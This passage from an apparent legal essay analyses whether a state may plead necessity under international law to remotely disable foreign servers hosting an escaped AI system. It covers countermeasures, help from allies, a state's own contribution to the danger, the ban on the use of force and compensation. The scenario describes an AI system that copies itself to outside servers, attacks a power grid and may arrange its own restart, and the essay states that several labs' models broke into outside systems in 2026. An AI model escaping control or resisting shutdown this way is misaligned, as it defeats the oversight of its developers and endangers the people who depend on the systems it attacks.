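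Article 25 speaks of precluding the wrongfulness of the act, and Lahmann finds that wording difficult to ignore. Arimatsu and Schmitt leave open whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. They agree that the wording suggests a justification, but note that the Commission's commentary sometimes supports reading it as an excuse. They also worry that a justification has a "quasi-legislative effect", because it makes breaking the rule legitimate, whereas an excuse leaves the rule as strong as before.

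Jackson and Paddeu's account of justification partly answers that worry. A rule remains in force even when a state is justified in departing from it, and the law can permit conduct that it merely tolerates. The acting state could therefore have acted lawfully without international law approving of what it did to the host.

The plea of necessity is better read as a justification on the present text, although governments describe its effect in different ways. Treating it as an excuse would arguably be fairer to an innocent host, because that would at least acknowledge that the host had suffered a wrong.

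### Whether the host state can respond

If necessity justifies the shutdown, the acting state has committed no wrongful act that would permit countermeasures. The host would then break the law itself if it responded by, for example, suspending a trade treaty with that state. If necessity only excuses the shutdown, the shutdown is still wrongful and the host may have a right to respond.

Even if necessity is only an excuse, the host's right to take countermeasures would be doubtful. Jackson and Paddeu explain that countermeasures enforce state responsibility. An excuse relieves the acting state of that responsibility, so the host would have to show that there was still some obligation to enforce. The host would have a much better case if the acting state kept its access to the servers after the danger had passed, because the plea would no longer cover that access, whether necessity is a justification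 or an excuse.

The two states are more likely to dispute whether the plea succeeds at all. The host might say that the forecast was wrong or that border filters would have protected the grid. If the host was right, the shutdown was wrongful and the host could take countermeasures, subject to the usual limits; otherwise, its response would be unlawful. With no court available in time, each government might act on its own view of the law, which is the kind of escalation Nikolai Ushakov described to the Commission in 1980. Treating necessity as an excuse could make this worse, because the host could claim a right to retaliate even after accepting that the emergency was real.

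The host has other options that do not depend on this debate. It can protest, demand the evidence, expel diplomats or block the acting state's access to its networks. It could also allow the operator to restart the 400 servers, but doing so knowing that the AI system would resume its attack would probably breach the host's duty of due diligence, if that duty is binding.

### When a more capable state carries out the shutdown

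Suppose the threatened state cannot get into the data centre's systems, but an ally can. This is realistic, since Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 both sought foreign help against hostile cyber operations.

If the ally carries out the shutdown itself, it breaks its own obligation to the host and needs its own defence. Lahmann would reserve the plea for states that are themselves in an emergency, and rejects a comparison with collective countermeasures. Estonia has supported such countermeasures as a way for allies to help stop violators, but a case of necessity may not involve a violator.

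A request from the threatened state probably does not solve the problem. *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law*, a post by Jackson and Paddeu on EJIL: Talk!, argues that a state cannot acquire a right to take countermeasures merely because an injured state asks it to. The post considers whether the ally could act as the injured state's agent, so that the act would legally be the injured state's own. Older writing on such arrangements required the affected state to be notified of them and to recognise them. In the example, the host would therefore have to agree to the arrangement, and a host willing to do that could simply consent to the shutdown.

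The ally's best argument is that Article 25 does not require the protected interest to be the ally's own. The example of the burning house also supports the ally, because anyone who can save the town by burning the house may do so. Jackson and Paddeu contrast this with a parent who saves their own child instead of two others. The parent's choice may be morally permissible, but it does not follow that a stranger may help. Whether an ally can plead necessity depends largely on which example its plea more closely resembles.

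Arimatsu and Schmitt are more open than Lahmann to collective action, and think there is a credible legal case for it if necessity is a justification. Without collective action, many states would have no effective response to a serious cyber operation, and might be tempted to call the operation an armed attack so that allies could join in self-defence. But collective action could escalate a dispute by bringing in more powerful states. Jackson and Paddeu also cite Martti Koskenniemi's concern that powerful states would choose which violations to act against. An ally could similarly decide which emergencies deserved its help, so collective action would reduce the inequality between states only for those with powerful allies.

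For now, Lahmann's narrower view is safer when the ally has no interest of its own at stake. If the ally's own grid is connected to the threatened one and would fail too, it can plead necessity on its own behalf.

An ally can more easily defend providing code or technical information. A justified shutdown is not a wrongful act, so Article 16 would not make the ally responsible for helping. Canada accepts assistance with countermeasures at the injured state's request if the injured state makes the decisions. The London research institute Chatham House also considers such assistance lawful within limits. Both positions concern countermeasures, so they support assistance under a plea of necessity only by analogy.

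The ally might break a separate obligation by helping. If it had learned of a weakness in the data centre through a confidential security agreement with the host, passing on that information could breach the agreement. In Lahmann's pipeline scenario, the United States has tools that it prepared through earlier intrusions into foreign systems. If any of those intrusions were unlawful, a later emergency would not excuse them, because there was no imminent peril when they took place.

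Article 16 also requires the ally to know the circumstances that make the assisted act wrongful. Lahmann notes that this could encourage allies to share as little information as possible, although a government that deliberately ignored credible evidence of illegality would still be responsible. Withholding information would be unfortunate here because the ally's engineers might be best able to check the 12-hour forecast.

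The ally could also lend the threatened state a cyber unit. Under Article 6, the unit's conduct is attributed only to the threatened state if the unit exercises that state's governmental authority and is under that state's exclusive direction and control. Jackson and Paddeu say that governments rarely give up all control over military units they lend, and they would probably be even more reluctant to do so with a unit that uses secret hacking tools.

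If both states make essential and coordinated contributions, Jackson and Paddeu would attribute the whole operation to both, and the ally would again need its own plea. Lahmann warns that assisting another state will often be hard to distinguish from acting for it. An ally could not easily claim that it merely assisted if it wrote the code, gained access to the servers and left only the final command to an official of the threatened state.

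A small threatened state might do better to hire a private security company. Jackson and Paddeu, writing about countermeasures, explain that a company would probably have no relevant obligations under international law and that its conduct would count as the hiring state's. That state would then need only its own plea of necessity, but the host state could still prosecute the company's employees under its hacking laws.

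## When the acting state helped to cause the danger

A state can plead necessity even if the host state is innocent, but under Article 25 the acting state cannot do so if it contributed to the emergency. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral" to rule out the plea.

The bar follows from the general principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Lahmann describes a second purpose, preventing moral hazard. A government that could always plead necessity once a danger became extreme would have less reason to prevent the danger.

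The commentary does not define how much contribution counts as substantial. Some threshold is needed because, as Sloane observes, a state in an emergency has nearly always contributed to it. Roberto Ago once wanted to require that the danger be "entirely beyond the control" of the state, which Sloane considers plainly unreasonable. Still, the Commission made this rule stricter than the ones for force majeure and distress. A state loses those pleas only if the situation is "due" to its conduct, alone or with other factors, whereas contributing to the situation is enough to lose the plea of necessity.

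Older practice offers little support for barring a state from pleading necessity when it helped to cause the danger. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, found that international decisions barely mentioned this bar before the disputes over Argentina's financial crisis. In a 1905 case, Venezuela had granted a French company a concession on disputed territory. A claims commission called this a "grave error" but still accepted what was in substance a defence of necessity. When governments discussed the draft in 1980, Brazil, Finland and Italy supported the bar, while others, including the United States and West Germany, had doubts. The International Court of Justice has since applied the bar to Hungary, and Lahmann considers it firmly established.

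### Causation or fault

Lawyers disagree about whether a state loses the plea whenever its conduct helped to cause the emergency, or only if it was also at fault. *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond 2021) describes several possible answers set out by a committee that reviewed one of the Argentine awards. On the most literal reading, any causal link defeats the plea, even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result. At the other extreme, the plea fails only if the state acted deliberately. Intermediate readings require recklessness or negligence.

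Tribunals disagree about when a state's own contribution to the danger rules out the plea. One held that well-intended but ill-conceived policies can be enough. Another required that the state had either directed its action towards the emergency or "must have known" that its policies would lead to one. Lahmann reports that Paddeu and Waibel, in *Necessity 20 Years On*, argue for requiring some degree of fault, such as negligence. Lahmann points out that the commentary does not mention fault, although earlier drafts of the Articles did.

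Manton would bar a state from pleading necessity only if it created the emergency deliberately, meaning that it intended the emergency or knew that its conduct was virtually certain to cause one. His example is Zimbabwe, which backed farm invasions to win political support and later pleaded necessity.

Under Manton's test, a government could gamble with a dangerous technology and still plead necessity, as long as it hoped no harm would result. A purely causal test would be too strict, because it would deny the plea even to a government that had taken every reasonable precaution. Negligence seems the best standard, although the text of Article 25 does not mention it. A tribunal could adopt it by treating a contribution as substantial only if a reasonable government would have acted differently.

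According to Manton, the acting state has to prove that it did not contribute to the danger, although one tribunal placed that burden on the other side. Placing it on the acting state makes sense in an AI emergency, because the best evidence of what a government knew about an AI system is in that government's own files. Diamond adds that no tribunal has limited how far back it may look, so a careless decision made eight years before the blackout could count as a contribution.

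### Weak cybersecurity as a contribution

A state that had no part in building the AI system may still have left its electricity grid poorly protected. The Tallinn Manual experts thought that a "mere failure to take preventive measures" to protect a state's own networks does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds their reasons unclear and disagrees. In 2004 the UN General Assembly called on states to protect critical information systems, for example through warning networks, exercises and contingency plans. In 2015 a UN expert group adopted a voluntary norm to the same effect. Lahmann leaves open the legal status of such norms, but he sees no reason to ignore them when asking whether a state contributed to an emergency.

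He would not require perfect security, and he would expect less of states with fewer resources. But "complete negligence" should defeat the plea if it helped to cause the emergency. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, argues similarly that a state that diligently used the resources it had against Covid-19 did not contribute to the crisis merely because they were inadequate.

Lahmann has the better argument. Suppose the AI system entered the acting state's grid through a flaw that engineers had known about for three years and could have fixed in an afternoon. The host state could fairly object to having its data centre disabled because of that neglect. If nobody had known about the flaw, the acting state would have a good answer to this objection. Where private companies run the grid, the relevant neglect is the government's failure to set or enforce security rules.

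### When the acting state is also the developer state

Suppose a company in the acting state built the AI system, which escaped and reached the 400 servers abroad. The state is responsible for the company's mistakes only in limited cases, such as when the company acted under the state's direction or control.

Alvarez-Jimenez argues that widespread private wrongdoing can count against a state that could have prevented it by enforcing its own laws. He treats such wrongdoing as under the state's control, which stretches the usual meaning of "control". It is simpler to say that the state contributed by failing to act. He does not demand perfect enforcement, since no state can police every citizen all the time.

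The table applies these rules to six things the government might have done. No tribunal has considered such a case, so the results are inferences.

| What the government did | Is it the state's own conduct? | If causation is enough | If negligence is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded the laboratory | Yes, though the laboratory's work usually is not | Plea fails if the system depended on the money | Plea survives unless the government disregarded a known risk |
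| Licensed the model | Yes | Plea probably fails | Plea fails if the review was careless |
| Declined to regulate | Yes, an omission | Uncertain | Plea fails only if waiting was unreasonable |
| Ignored a warning | Yes, an omission | Plea fails if a response would probably have prevented the emergency | Same, if the warning was credible |
| Let the model's weights be stolen | Yes, if a public body held them; otherwise only the failure to require protection | Plea probably fails if a public body held them | Plea fails if the government was careless about security |
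| Used the system itself | Yes | Plea fails if the use led to the escape | Plea fails if the use was also careless |

General research grants would rarely amount to a substantial contribution to the danger. If public money covered 2% of the laboratory's costs, the company would probably have built the system without it. A contract that paid for most of the model's training would more likely qualify. If officials also directed the work, the laboratory's mistakes might count as the state's.

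A licence is more directly connected to the harm than a grant, because it is a decision that this model may operate. But a purely causal test could be harsher on a government that examined and approved the model than on one that examined nothing, so a tribunal should ask how well the regulator did its job.

A state's failure to regulate is harder to judge. Manton reports that Brigitte Stern, an arbitrator in two of the Argentine cases, asked whether the United States should be responsible for the worldwide subprime crisis because its regulator had not monitored the banks closely enough. She was arguing that tribunals should not lightly assume that a state contributed to a crisis in a market economy. The same caution seems right for AI, at least while the risks are uncertain.

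Alvarez-Jimenez would let a government follow a minority scientific view at first, but not keep to it once the policy was clearly failing. On this approach, a government that declined to regulate in 2023 because respected experts thought the risk was small might still be able to plead necessity, but the same policy would be harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026. He also thinks that disagreement between national and regional governments is normal in a crisis, but can count as contributing to the crisis if it persists while the harm grows.

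Diamond argues that if a state broke an international duty meant to prevent the emergency, that would be obvious evidence that it contributed to the emergency. He was writing about pandemics, for which states have accepted duties to prepare. If states accepted similar duties for AI, one that broke them could lose the plea more easily than one that had never accepted them. This might make some governments reluctant to accept such duties, but it would also give those that did another reason to comply.

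Ignoring a specific warning is much stronger evidence that a state contributed to the danger than a general failure to regulate. If the company told the government six weeks before the emergency that the model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, and officials filed the report unread, they could hardly claim afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable. A general warning that advanced AI may be dangerous is much weaker evidence, because governments receive many of them. Officials may also need time to check a report, and Alvarez-Jimenez distinguishes between waiting while the facts are unclear and sustained denial of the evidence.

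A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If thieves stole the weights from the company, both the theft and the company's poor security would normally be private conduct. The government's contribution to the danger would depend on whether it should have required better protection. The Tallinn experts' lenient view may not help the government, because they were discussing protection against the operation that causes the peril, while the theft happened earlier and only made that operation possible.

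The acting state's contribution is clearest if one of its own agencies was using the system, perhaps to search foreign networks for weaknesses, and lost control of it, because the conduct was then undoubtedly the state's own. But the agency might keep its role secret, and the host state might never learn of it.

Several minor contributions could together be substantial, for instance if the acting state had funded the laboratory, approved the model after a brief review and then reacted slowly to a warning. Its conduct during the emergency may also matter, since Diamond notes that one tribunal took such conduct into account. If the acting state's clumsy first attempt to block the AI system caused it to attack sooner, the host state could cite that as a contribution.

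### The states most able to act

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose models broke into outside systems in 2026, are all American companies. The United States is also one of the few countries that might be able to disable particular servers abroad within hours. A small country with no AI industry is much less likely to have contributed to the emergency, but it probably could not disable the servers.

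Article 25 denies the plea of necessity to any state that contributed to the danger. This bar is a useful check on powerful states and partly answers the complaint that necessity favours them, but it could also mean that no state is both able to act and entitled to the plea. If necessity counts as a justification, a threatened state that did not contribute could avoid this problem by carrying out the shutdown itself, using code from the developer state. The developer state could not plead necessity for a shutdown it carried out on the threatened state's behalf, because the bar applies whichever state's interest is being protected.

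The host state's consent can justify disabling the servers no matter who caused the emergency, so a developer state should try especially hard to get it. It could offer the host its engineers, its evidence and a promise to pay for any damage. To make that offer credible, it may have to admit that the system came from its territory, a fact its government might be tempted to hide.

### Past mistakes and extreme danger

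The economist and lawyer Alan Sykes, whom Manton quotes, finds it "uncomfortable" to stop a country from averting disaster because of its officials' past mistakes. Sloane cites Sarah Heathcote's similar worry that a state could not plead necessity to save its own population if it had contributed to the danger. In 1980, West Germany imagined a tanker like the *Torrey Canyon* running aground because the coastal state had failed to mark a newly discovered reef, and thought it would be unfair to forbid that state to bomb the tanker.

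This is persuasive for a wreck that is already leaking oil, but less so for a working data centre, because the harm from the developer state's mistake would fall on a country that had no part in it. The people of the acting state may not deserve a blackout, but unlike patients in the host state, they had at least some connection to the government that made the mistake.

The objection is stronger if the AI system threatens dozens of countries. In that case, most of the people at risk had no influence over the developer state's AI policy either, and barring the plea would discourage action by the one government that might be able to save them.

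Article 25 applies the bar "in any case", so a tribunal could not lift it just because the danger was extreme. But it could require negligence for the bar to apply, and judge the government's decisions by what officials knew at the time. Alvarez-Jimenez borrows a test from the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, under which a policy decision is judged by whether its chance of success justified it, given the likely benefits and the cost of failure. For a licensed AI model, a tribunal would ask whether the expected benefits were worth the risk of an escape, as far as officials could have estimated it. This would protect a government whose reasonable decision turned out badly through bad luck.

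The plea would not protect a state that had been clearly careless. Some national courts can accept a necessity defence in part, as Sloane notes, but Article 25 does not allow this. The tribunal would then have to find the shutdown wrongful, although it might still consider the emergency when deciding what the acting state owed. That seems fair if the state shut down only the 400 servers and the operator could restart them, because the compensation would probably be small compared with the cost of a national blackout.

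## Remote disabling and the ban on the use of force

A state that meets all the conditions discussed so far may still be unable to plead necessity if it disables the servers by force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Necessity is not among the exceptions to this ban. The Charter contains two, for self-defence against an armed attack and for action that the Security Council has authorised, and CCDCOE's *Use of force* also treats force as lawful if the state where it is used has consented.

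The ban on the use of force binds only states, so the AI system in the worked example could not breach it by blacking out a country unless a state were responsible for what the system did. A state could breach the ban if one of its agencies disabled the servers.

Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, neither necessity nor any other circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Conclusion 18 of the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) restates the rule, and the commentary adds that one genocide cannot justify another. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal relied on Article 26 in holding that Zimbabwe could not plead necessity for discrimination. Whether necessity can ever excuse the use of force therefore depends largely on how much of the ban on force is peremptory.

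### How the Tallinn experts divided

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts could not agree on whether necessity can justify force. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that some would accept force only in self-defence or with Security Council authority. These experts considered force so grave that it needs a specific exception to the ban. They also argued that force by definition harms an essential interest of another state, so it could not meet Article 25's condition on harm to others.

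The remaining experts would allow force under necessity in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no lawful response when neither self-defence nor countermeasures are available. They added that an operation can count as force merely because it permanently stops a system from working. A complete ban would therefore rule out some effective measures that cause no destruction or injury.

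The claim that force always harms an essential interest seems too broad. Destroying one server out of 10,000 might count as force on a strict view, but it would hardly harm an essential interest of the host state. The argument for allowing force identifies a real gap, but the gap is part of the Charter's design. If only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, as the International Court of Justice has held, a state that suffers a lesser use of force must already respond without force. The argument also has little weight in the worked example as long as a reversible shutdown would work, because the acting state could then respond effectively without force.

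### Whether the whole ban is peremptory

In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, Schaller treats the whole ban in Article 2(4) as peremptory and concludes that necessity provides no legal basis for military action. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that only the ban on aggression, the most serious kind of unlawful force, is peremptory. They reason that a peremptory norm has no exceptions, whereas force is lawful in self-defence, with Security Council authority or by consent. If they are right, Article 26 does not stop a state from pleading necessity for lesser uses of force.

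Johnston (2021) proposes a solution to the problem of exceptions. A peremptory norm can be narrower than the ordinary rule on which it is based. She argues that if a peremptory norm on the use of force exists, it must cover force used without the other state's consent that is neither validly authorised nor lawful self-defence. This norm needs no exceptions because it does not cover lawful uses of force. It would cover force that a state could justify only by pleading necessity, so Article 26 would rule out the plea.

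Her definition depends on what states accept. If they generally accepted necessity as a reason for using force, that would be evidence against her definition, but there is little sign that they do. Kajtár (2021), in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*, counts only two occasions since 1945 on which a state has relied on necessity to justify using force, both by Belgium, for its interventions in Congo in 1960 and Kosovo in 1999. Yugoslavia replied in 1999 that the plea could not apply to the breach of a peremptory norm. Johnston is also convinced by Olivier Corten's evidence that states regard the ban on force, and not merely the ban on aggression, as peremptory.

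Both sides can quote the International Law Commission on whether the ban on force in general is peremptory. Its 2022 list of peremptory norms includes "the prohibition of aggression" and does not mention force in general. But the Commission explained that the list was not exhaustive and that it had repeated its earlier wording without defining the scope of each norm. It also recalled its 1966 statement that the Charter's ban on force was a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule.

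The Commission's 1980 report on the draft article about necessity is just as contested. Ian Johnstone and Maria Agius, whose work Kajtár discusses, read it as allowing for force short of aggression. Kajtár replies by quoting the Commission's statement that the duty to refrain from "any forcible violation" of another state's territorial integrity is peremptory beyond doubt. Agius also relies on the International Court of Justice's 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier, because the Court considered necessity on the merits. The opinion is weak support, since Israel did not regard building the barrier as a use of force.

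Schaller's view has more support. Even *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, which challenges that view, accepts that an overwhelming majority of scholars regard the ban as peremptory. The exact limits of the peremptory norm are less certain, and they matter most for small operations that damage equipment but hurt nobody.

### Obstacles that do not depend on Article 26

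Even if Arimatsu and Schmitt are right that the peremptory norm covers only aggression, Article 25 still bars the plea if the obligation in question excludes it. Kajtár argues that the Charter's system of rules on force implicitly excludes it. This is persuasive because self-defence is already a rule for extreme danger, and a wider plea of necessity would let states avoid its requirement of an armed attack.

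Paragraph 21 of the Commission's commentary on Article 25 excludes from the plea any conduct that primary rules already govern in principle. The Commission considered this particularly important for the rules on force. A state therefore cannot break those rules and then plead Article 25. It must find permission to use force in the rules themselves, though ideas similar to necessity may influence how states write and interpret them.

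Paragraph 21 nearly settles the matter, but it leaves some room for argument. The only forcible measure it discusses in any detail is humanitarian intervention, and the Commission did not decide whether that is lawful. The commentary is also not a treaty, and the Tallinn experts still disagreed 16 years after its publication. A government could argue that the Commission was thinking of troops and bombs, not a remote operation that ruins a few hundred computers. Roberto Ago wanted in 1980 to let a state cross a border to deal with a fire, which gives that argument some support. The argument would still be a weak basis for a deliberate use of force.

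Vidmar treats self-defence and Security Council authorisation as justifications, which make force legally warranted. As a compromise, necessity might instead work as a partial excuse, so that the force remained unlawful but the emergency reduced the acting state's responsibility for it. Article 26 does not provide for this, but other governments might well hold a state less responsible if it had destroyed some servers to save thousands of lives.

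### When a cyber operation counts as force

These obstacles matter only if the operation is a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed governments' positions and found that every state that had addressed whether a cyber operation is a use of force looked at its consequences. Many governments compare the operation's "scale and effects" with those of a conventional use of force. The United States asks whether the physical damage resembles what a bomb or missile would do. The 55 members of the African Union adopted a similar comparison in 2024.

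Governments agree that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes serious injury or extensive physical damage. Poland's example is permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway network to make trains collide. Australia also counts indirect consequences that the acting state could reasonably expect.

States and experts agree much less about operations that cause no physical damage. France does not require such damage for an operation to count as force, and considers the operation's origin, the depth of the intrusion, its effects and the nature of the target. Denmark's factors include how severe, immediate and invasive the operation is and whether it has a military character. The African Union adds how long it lasts. The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out that very serious economic harm could count as force, and Norway thinks that sabotaging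 a country's banking system may do so. The Tallinn experts thought that, of the factors they considered, only severity could be decisive alone. Schmitt and Pakkam think a temporary denial of service that causes only inconvenience is unlikely to count as force.

More recent work has not resolved this. A study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) examined how states interpret the law of war differently, including on data deletion and loss of functionality. The law of war has a different test from Article 2(4), but under both, states have to decide how to treat harm without physical damage. According to ComplexDiscovery, five NATO members, including Iceland and Turkey, had published no position on international law in cyberspace by early 2026. If the data centre were in one of those countries, the acting state could not look up what the host regarded as force.

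These factors give the acting state some control over how other governments will classify its operation. A civilian agency that disables 400 servers for a few hours is less likely to be seen as using force than a military command that takes over the whole site. The United States also considers intent, which would help a state that could show it was acting only against the AI system. However, an operation that killed patients would still be a use of force, even if the state had good intentions.

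### Five operations against the servers

The table compares five operations that the acting state might carry out without the host state's consent. The results are inferences, since no court has classified such operations, and they assume that the acting state meets every other condition of Article 25.

| Operation | Is it force? | Plea available if necessity can never cover force? | Plea available if it can cover force short of aggression? |
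|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the accounts that the AI system uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down the 400 servers reversibly | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe the servers' storage | Disputed, and depends on what is lost | Only if it is not force | Yes |
| Damage the chips beyond repair | Probably | Probably not | Possibly |
| Bomb the site | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |

To suspend the accounts, the acting state would have to enter the cloud company's systems, but the servers would keep working for other customers. On the American view, the state might not need to plead necessity. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recounts that Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that remote operations on devices in another country were not automatically unlawful, particularly those with little or no effect. France would consider the operation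 a violation of sovereignty, and the acting state could then plead necessity to justify it.

A reversible shutdown of the 400 servers has more effect but damages nothing. Cutting power to the whole site would also be reversible, but it might count as force if the acting state could foresee that it would cause deaths in the 20 hospitals.

Wiping the storage leaves the equipment intact, and the operator could reinstall the software and rent the servers out again. If the only data lost was an unauthorised copy of an AI model, few governments would be likely to call the wipe a use of force. If one of the servers also held the only copy of a hospital's records, the loss would be permanent and people might die as a result. When the acting state gives the command, it may not know which data it will destroy.

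Damaging the chips is close to a conventional attack on property. If each of the 400 servers holds eight processors worth $30,000 each, the operation would destroy equipment worth $96 million. A comparison with a bomb or missile then seems fairly natural, although a government could argue that damage to 4% of one commercial site is too limited to justify it. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious code that physically damaged machines at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Arimatsu and Schmitt attribute it to the United States and Israel.

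Destroying chips also risks escalation. The United States regards every use of force as an armed attack, so a host state that shared this view could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

Bombing the site would be a use of force on any view, and very probably aggression. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, the UN General Assembly condemned the attack as a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression", in a resolution that the International Law Commission cites. Bombing a data centre because of what an AI system there might do would be open to the same description. Even the Tallinn experts who would allow some force under necessity could not easily defend such an attack, because Arimatsu and Schmitt also accept that the ban on aggression is peremptory. A state that wanted to bomb the site would need the host state's consent, Security Council authority or a valid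 claim of self-defence.

### When a reversible shutdown does not last

Permanent loss of function is the hardest case for AI hosting, because a temporary shutdown is the easiest operation to defend but may be the least effective. The host state's shutdown order would come about 60 hours too late, so the acting state has to keep the AI system off for at least that long. But data centres use software that automatically restarts failed machines or moves their work to other servers. The operator might also mistake the shutdown for an ordinary fault and restart the machines by hand, and the AI system might have arranged its own recovery.

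To disable the servers lastingly, the acting state might have to corrupt their firmware, the built-in software that a server needs to start. This would cause no visible physical damage, but the machines might be useless until someone replaced their parts. Corrupting the firmware would be comparable to damaging the chips if permanent loss of function is enough for force, but closer to a shutdown if force requires visible physical damage. The success of the plea would then depend on a threshold on which governments have not agreed.

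Even the word "permanent" is unclear. A server that a technician can repair in an hour has not permanently lost its function, but one that needs a part with a six-month delivery time may have, for most practical purposes. The result also depends on whether a court considers the function of the AI system or of the server. Deleting the AI system ends that system's function, but the server can still do the work its owner bought it for. The server's function seems the better test, because the ban on force protects the host state, not an AI system that nobody authorised.

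The acting state should therefore look for ways to prolong the effect of a reversible measure. It could keep its access to the servers and shut them down again whenever they restarted, for as long as the danger continued. That would prolong the violation of sovereignty, but interrupting 400 servers for 60 hours would still fall far short of a use of force. The state could also encrypt the servers' storage and give the key to the host government, which would prevent a restart from those disks without destroying any data. It would have to keep the encryption well away from the payment system at the same site, since Norway has said that using encrypting viruses against a country's banks may amount to a use of force.

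The simplest solution is to persuade the operator to leave the servers off once they are down, because the acting state would then have no reason to damage anything.

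## Compensation and restoration after the shutdown

Even if its plea of necessity holds, a state that has shut down the 400 servers must still settle with the host state when to return them and who bears the cost. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility sets when the servers must be returned but leaves open who bears the cost.

### When the obligation revives

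Under Article 27(a), the plea covers a breach only while the necessity lasts. The International Court of Justice held in the Danube case that once the necessity ends, "the duty to comply with treaty obligations revives". If the danger recedes gradually, the obligation returns gradually. For example, once engineers have cleared 300 of the 400 servers, the acting state must release those 300 but can still hold the other 100.

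In the worked example, the necessity may end while the AI system is still dangerous. If the acting state shuts the servers down just before the blackout, the host state's own order takes effect about 60 hours later. The host can then keep the system off by itself, so the foreign operation is no longer the only way to protect the grid. If the acting state keeps its access for five days, the plea covers only about the first 60 hours, unless the host's order is late or nobody enforces it.

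### Whether the acting state has to pay

Under Article 27(b), a plea of necessity is "without prejudice" to compensation for "any material loss caused by the act in question". The clause neither creates nor excludes a duty to pay. The Commission's commentary called compensation a proper condition for relying on the plea "in certain cases", because a state could otherwise make an innocent country bear the cost of protecting the state's own interests. The Commission did not specify the cases, and left the states concerned to agree on whether to pay and how much.

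In the Danube case, the Court noted Hungary's acknowledgement that necessity "would not exempt it from its duty to compensate its partner". Slovakia agreed that fairness and common sense called for payment, but warned that states might buy their way out of their obligations.

The Court's statement gives only limited support for a duty to compensate. Paddeu, in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, points out that the Court was only describing Hungary's position, and that it rejected Hungary's plea anyway. She found that just over a dozen states had expressed a view on the duty, and that their views conflicted. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted that it could arise in cases of necessity. France rejected compensation after any successful defence, Chile rejected it for necessity in particular, and Argentina and Zimbabwe denied owing it when foreign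 investors sued them. She concludes that customary law contains no such duty.

Her argument depends partly on treating necessity as a justification. If the shutdown was lawful, there is no wrong to repair, and the law does not normally make anyone pay for harm they cause lawfully. A duty to pay would therefore need a separate basis in treaty or custom, and the plea's temporary nature does not provide one. In Paddeu's example, a state owes its neighbour ten tonnes of rice on the first of every month, and an emergency prevents delivery from 10 February to 15 July. The state must deliver again on 1 August, but whether it owes anything for the five deliveries it missed is a separate question.

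She also reviews the older cases cited by supporters of a duty to compensate. In 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship taking rice to Bordeaux, and the British government bought the cargo at its invoice price plus 10%. The owner wanted the Bordeaux price. Britain pleaded necessity, citing a threatened famine. One of the five commissioners thought that even a real famine would not entitle Britain to buy on worse terms than the owner could have got elsewhere. But he wrote only for himself, the commission rejected the plea on the facts, and it could decide on grounds of equity as well as law.

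The *Caroline* affair offers better, though limited, support for compensating the owner of a data centre. Lord Ashburton first wrote that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the ship had been innocent private property, although he thought it was part of the rebels' armament. He then withdrew the letter and replaced it with one that omitted the passage. A company that rented out 400 servers without knowing what would run on them is much closer to the innocent owner Ashburton described. But the passage is very weak evidence of customary law, because its wording was hesitant and Ashburton removed it.

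Paddeu seems right that states have not accepted a general duty to pay. The 1969 oil convention is also evidence against such a duty, since it requires compensation only for measures that go beyond what was reasonably necessary. Her starting point is less secure, because the Court's description of necessity sounds more like an excuse. The Court said that a genuine necessity would have meant that Hungary did not incur responsibility, but not that it had complied with its treaty obligations. Paddeu accepts that if necessity were an excuse, compensation for material loss would be a limited form of reparation and would need no separate source.

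The acting state would be wise to promise compensation before it acts, even if the law does not require it. A state that refuses to pay an innocent host gives other governments a reason to reject its plea. Slovakia's worry is easily answered, because a state that promised compensation would still have to meet every condition in Article 25.

The International Law Commission may yet clarify the matter. It took up compensation for wrongful acts as a topic in 2025, and its progress guide, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026), listed the work as unfinished in June. The original proposal, Paparinskis's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2024), separated payment for wrongful conduct from payment for lawful conduct, which would probably have excluded Article 27(b). Chile has since proposed including it. Oyarzábal, a member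 of the Commission, supported Chile's proposal in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) and asked for rules on when compensation is owed and how to measure it.

### Who would pay whom

The commentary refers to losses of "any State directly affected". If a duty exists, the acting state would owe compensation to the host state, which would have to divide it among the data centre's operator and its customers. A neighbouring country whose hospitals lost their records could argue that it was directly affected too. Article 27 gives the operator no claim of its own, although an investment treaty might.

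The developer state owes nothing under Article 27(b) unless it carried out the shutdown. But if the developer state broke an international duty by letting the AI system escape, the acting state might have a separate claim against it and could try to recover what was paid to the host.

### What follows if the plea fails

If the plea fails, the shutdown was wrongful and the acting state owes full reparation. It has to undo every effect of the shutdown as far as it can, a standard that a 1928 judgment set and the Court repeated in the Danube case.

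| Consequence | Plea succeeds | Plea fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Disputed, and for material loss only | Due for all financially assessable damage, including proven loss of profits |
| Restitution | None, but the state must comply with its obligation again | Due, unless it is impossible or wholly out of proportion to its benefit |
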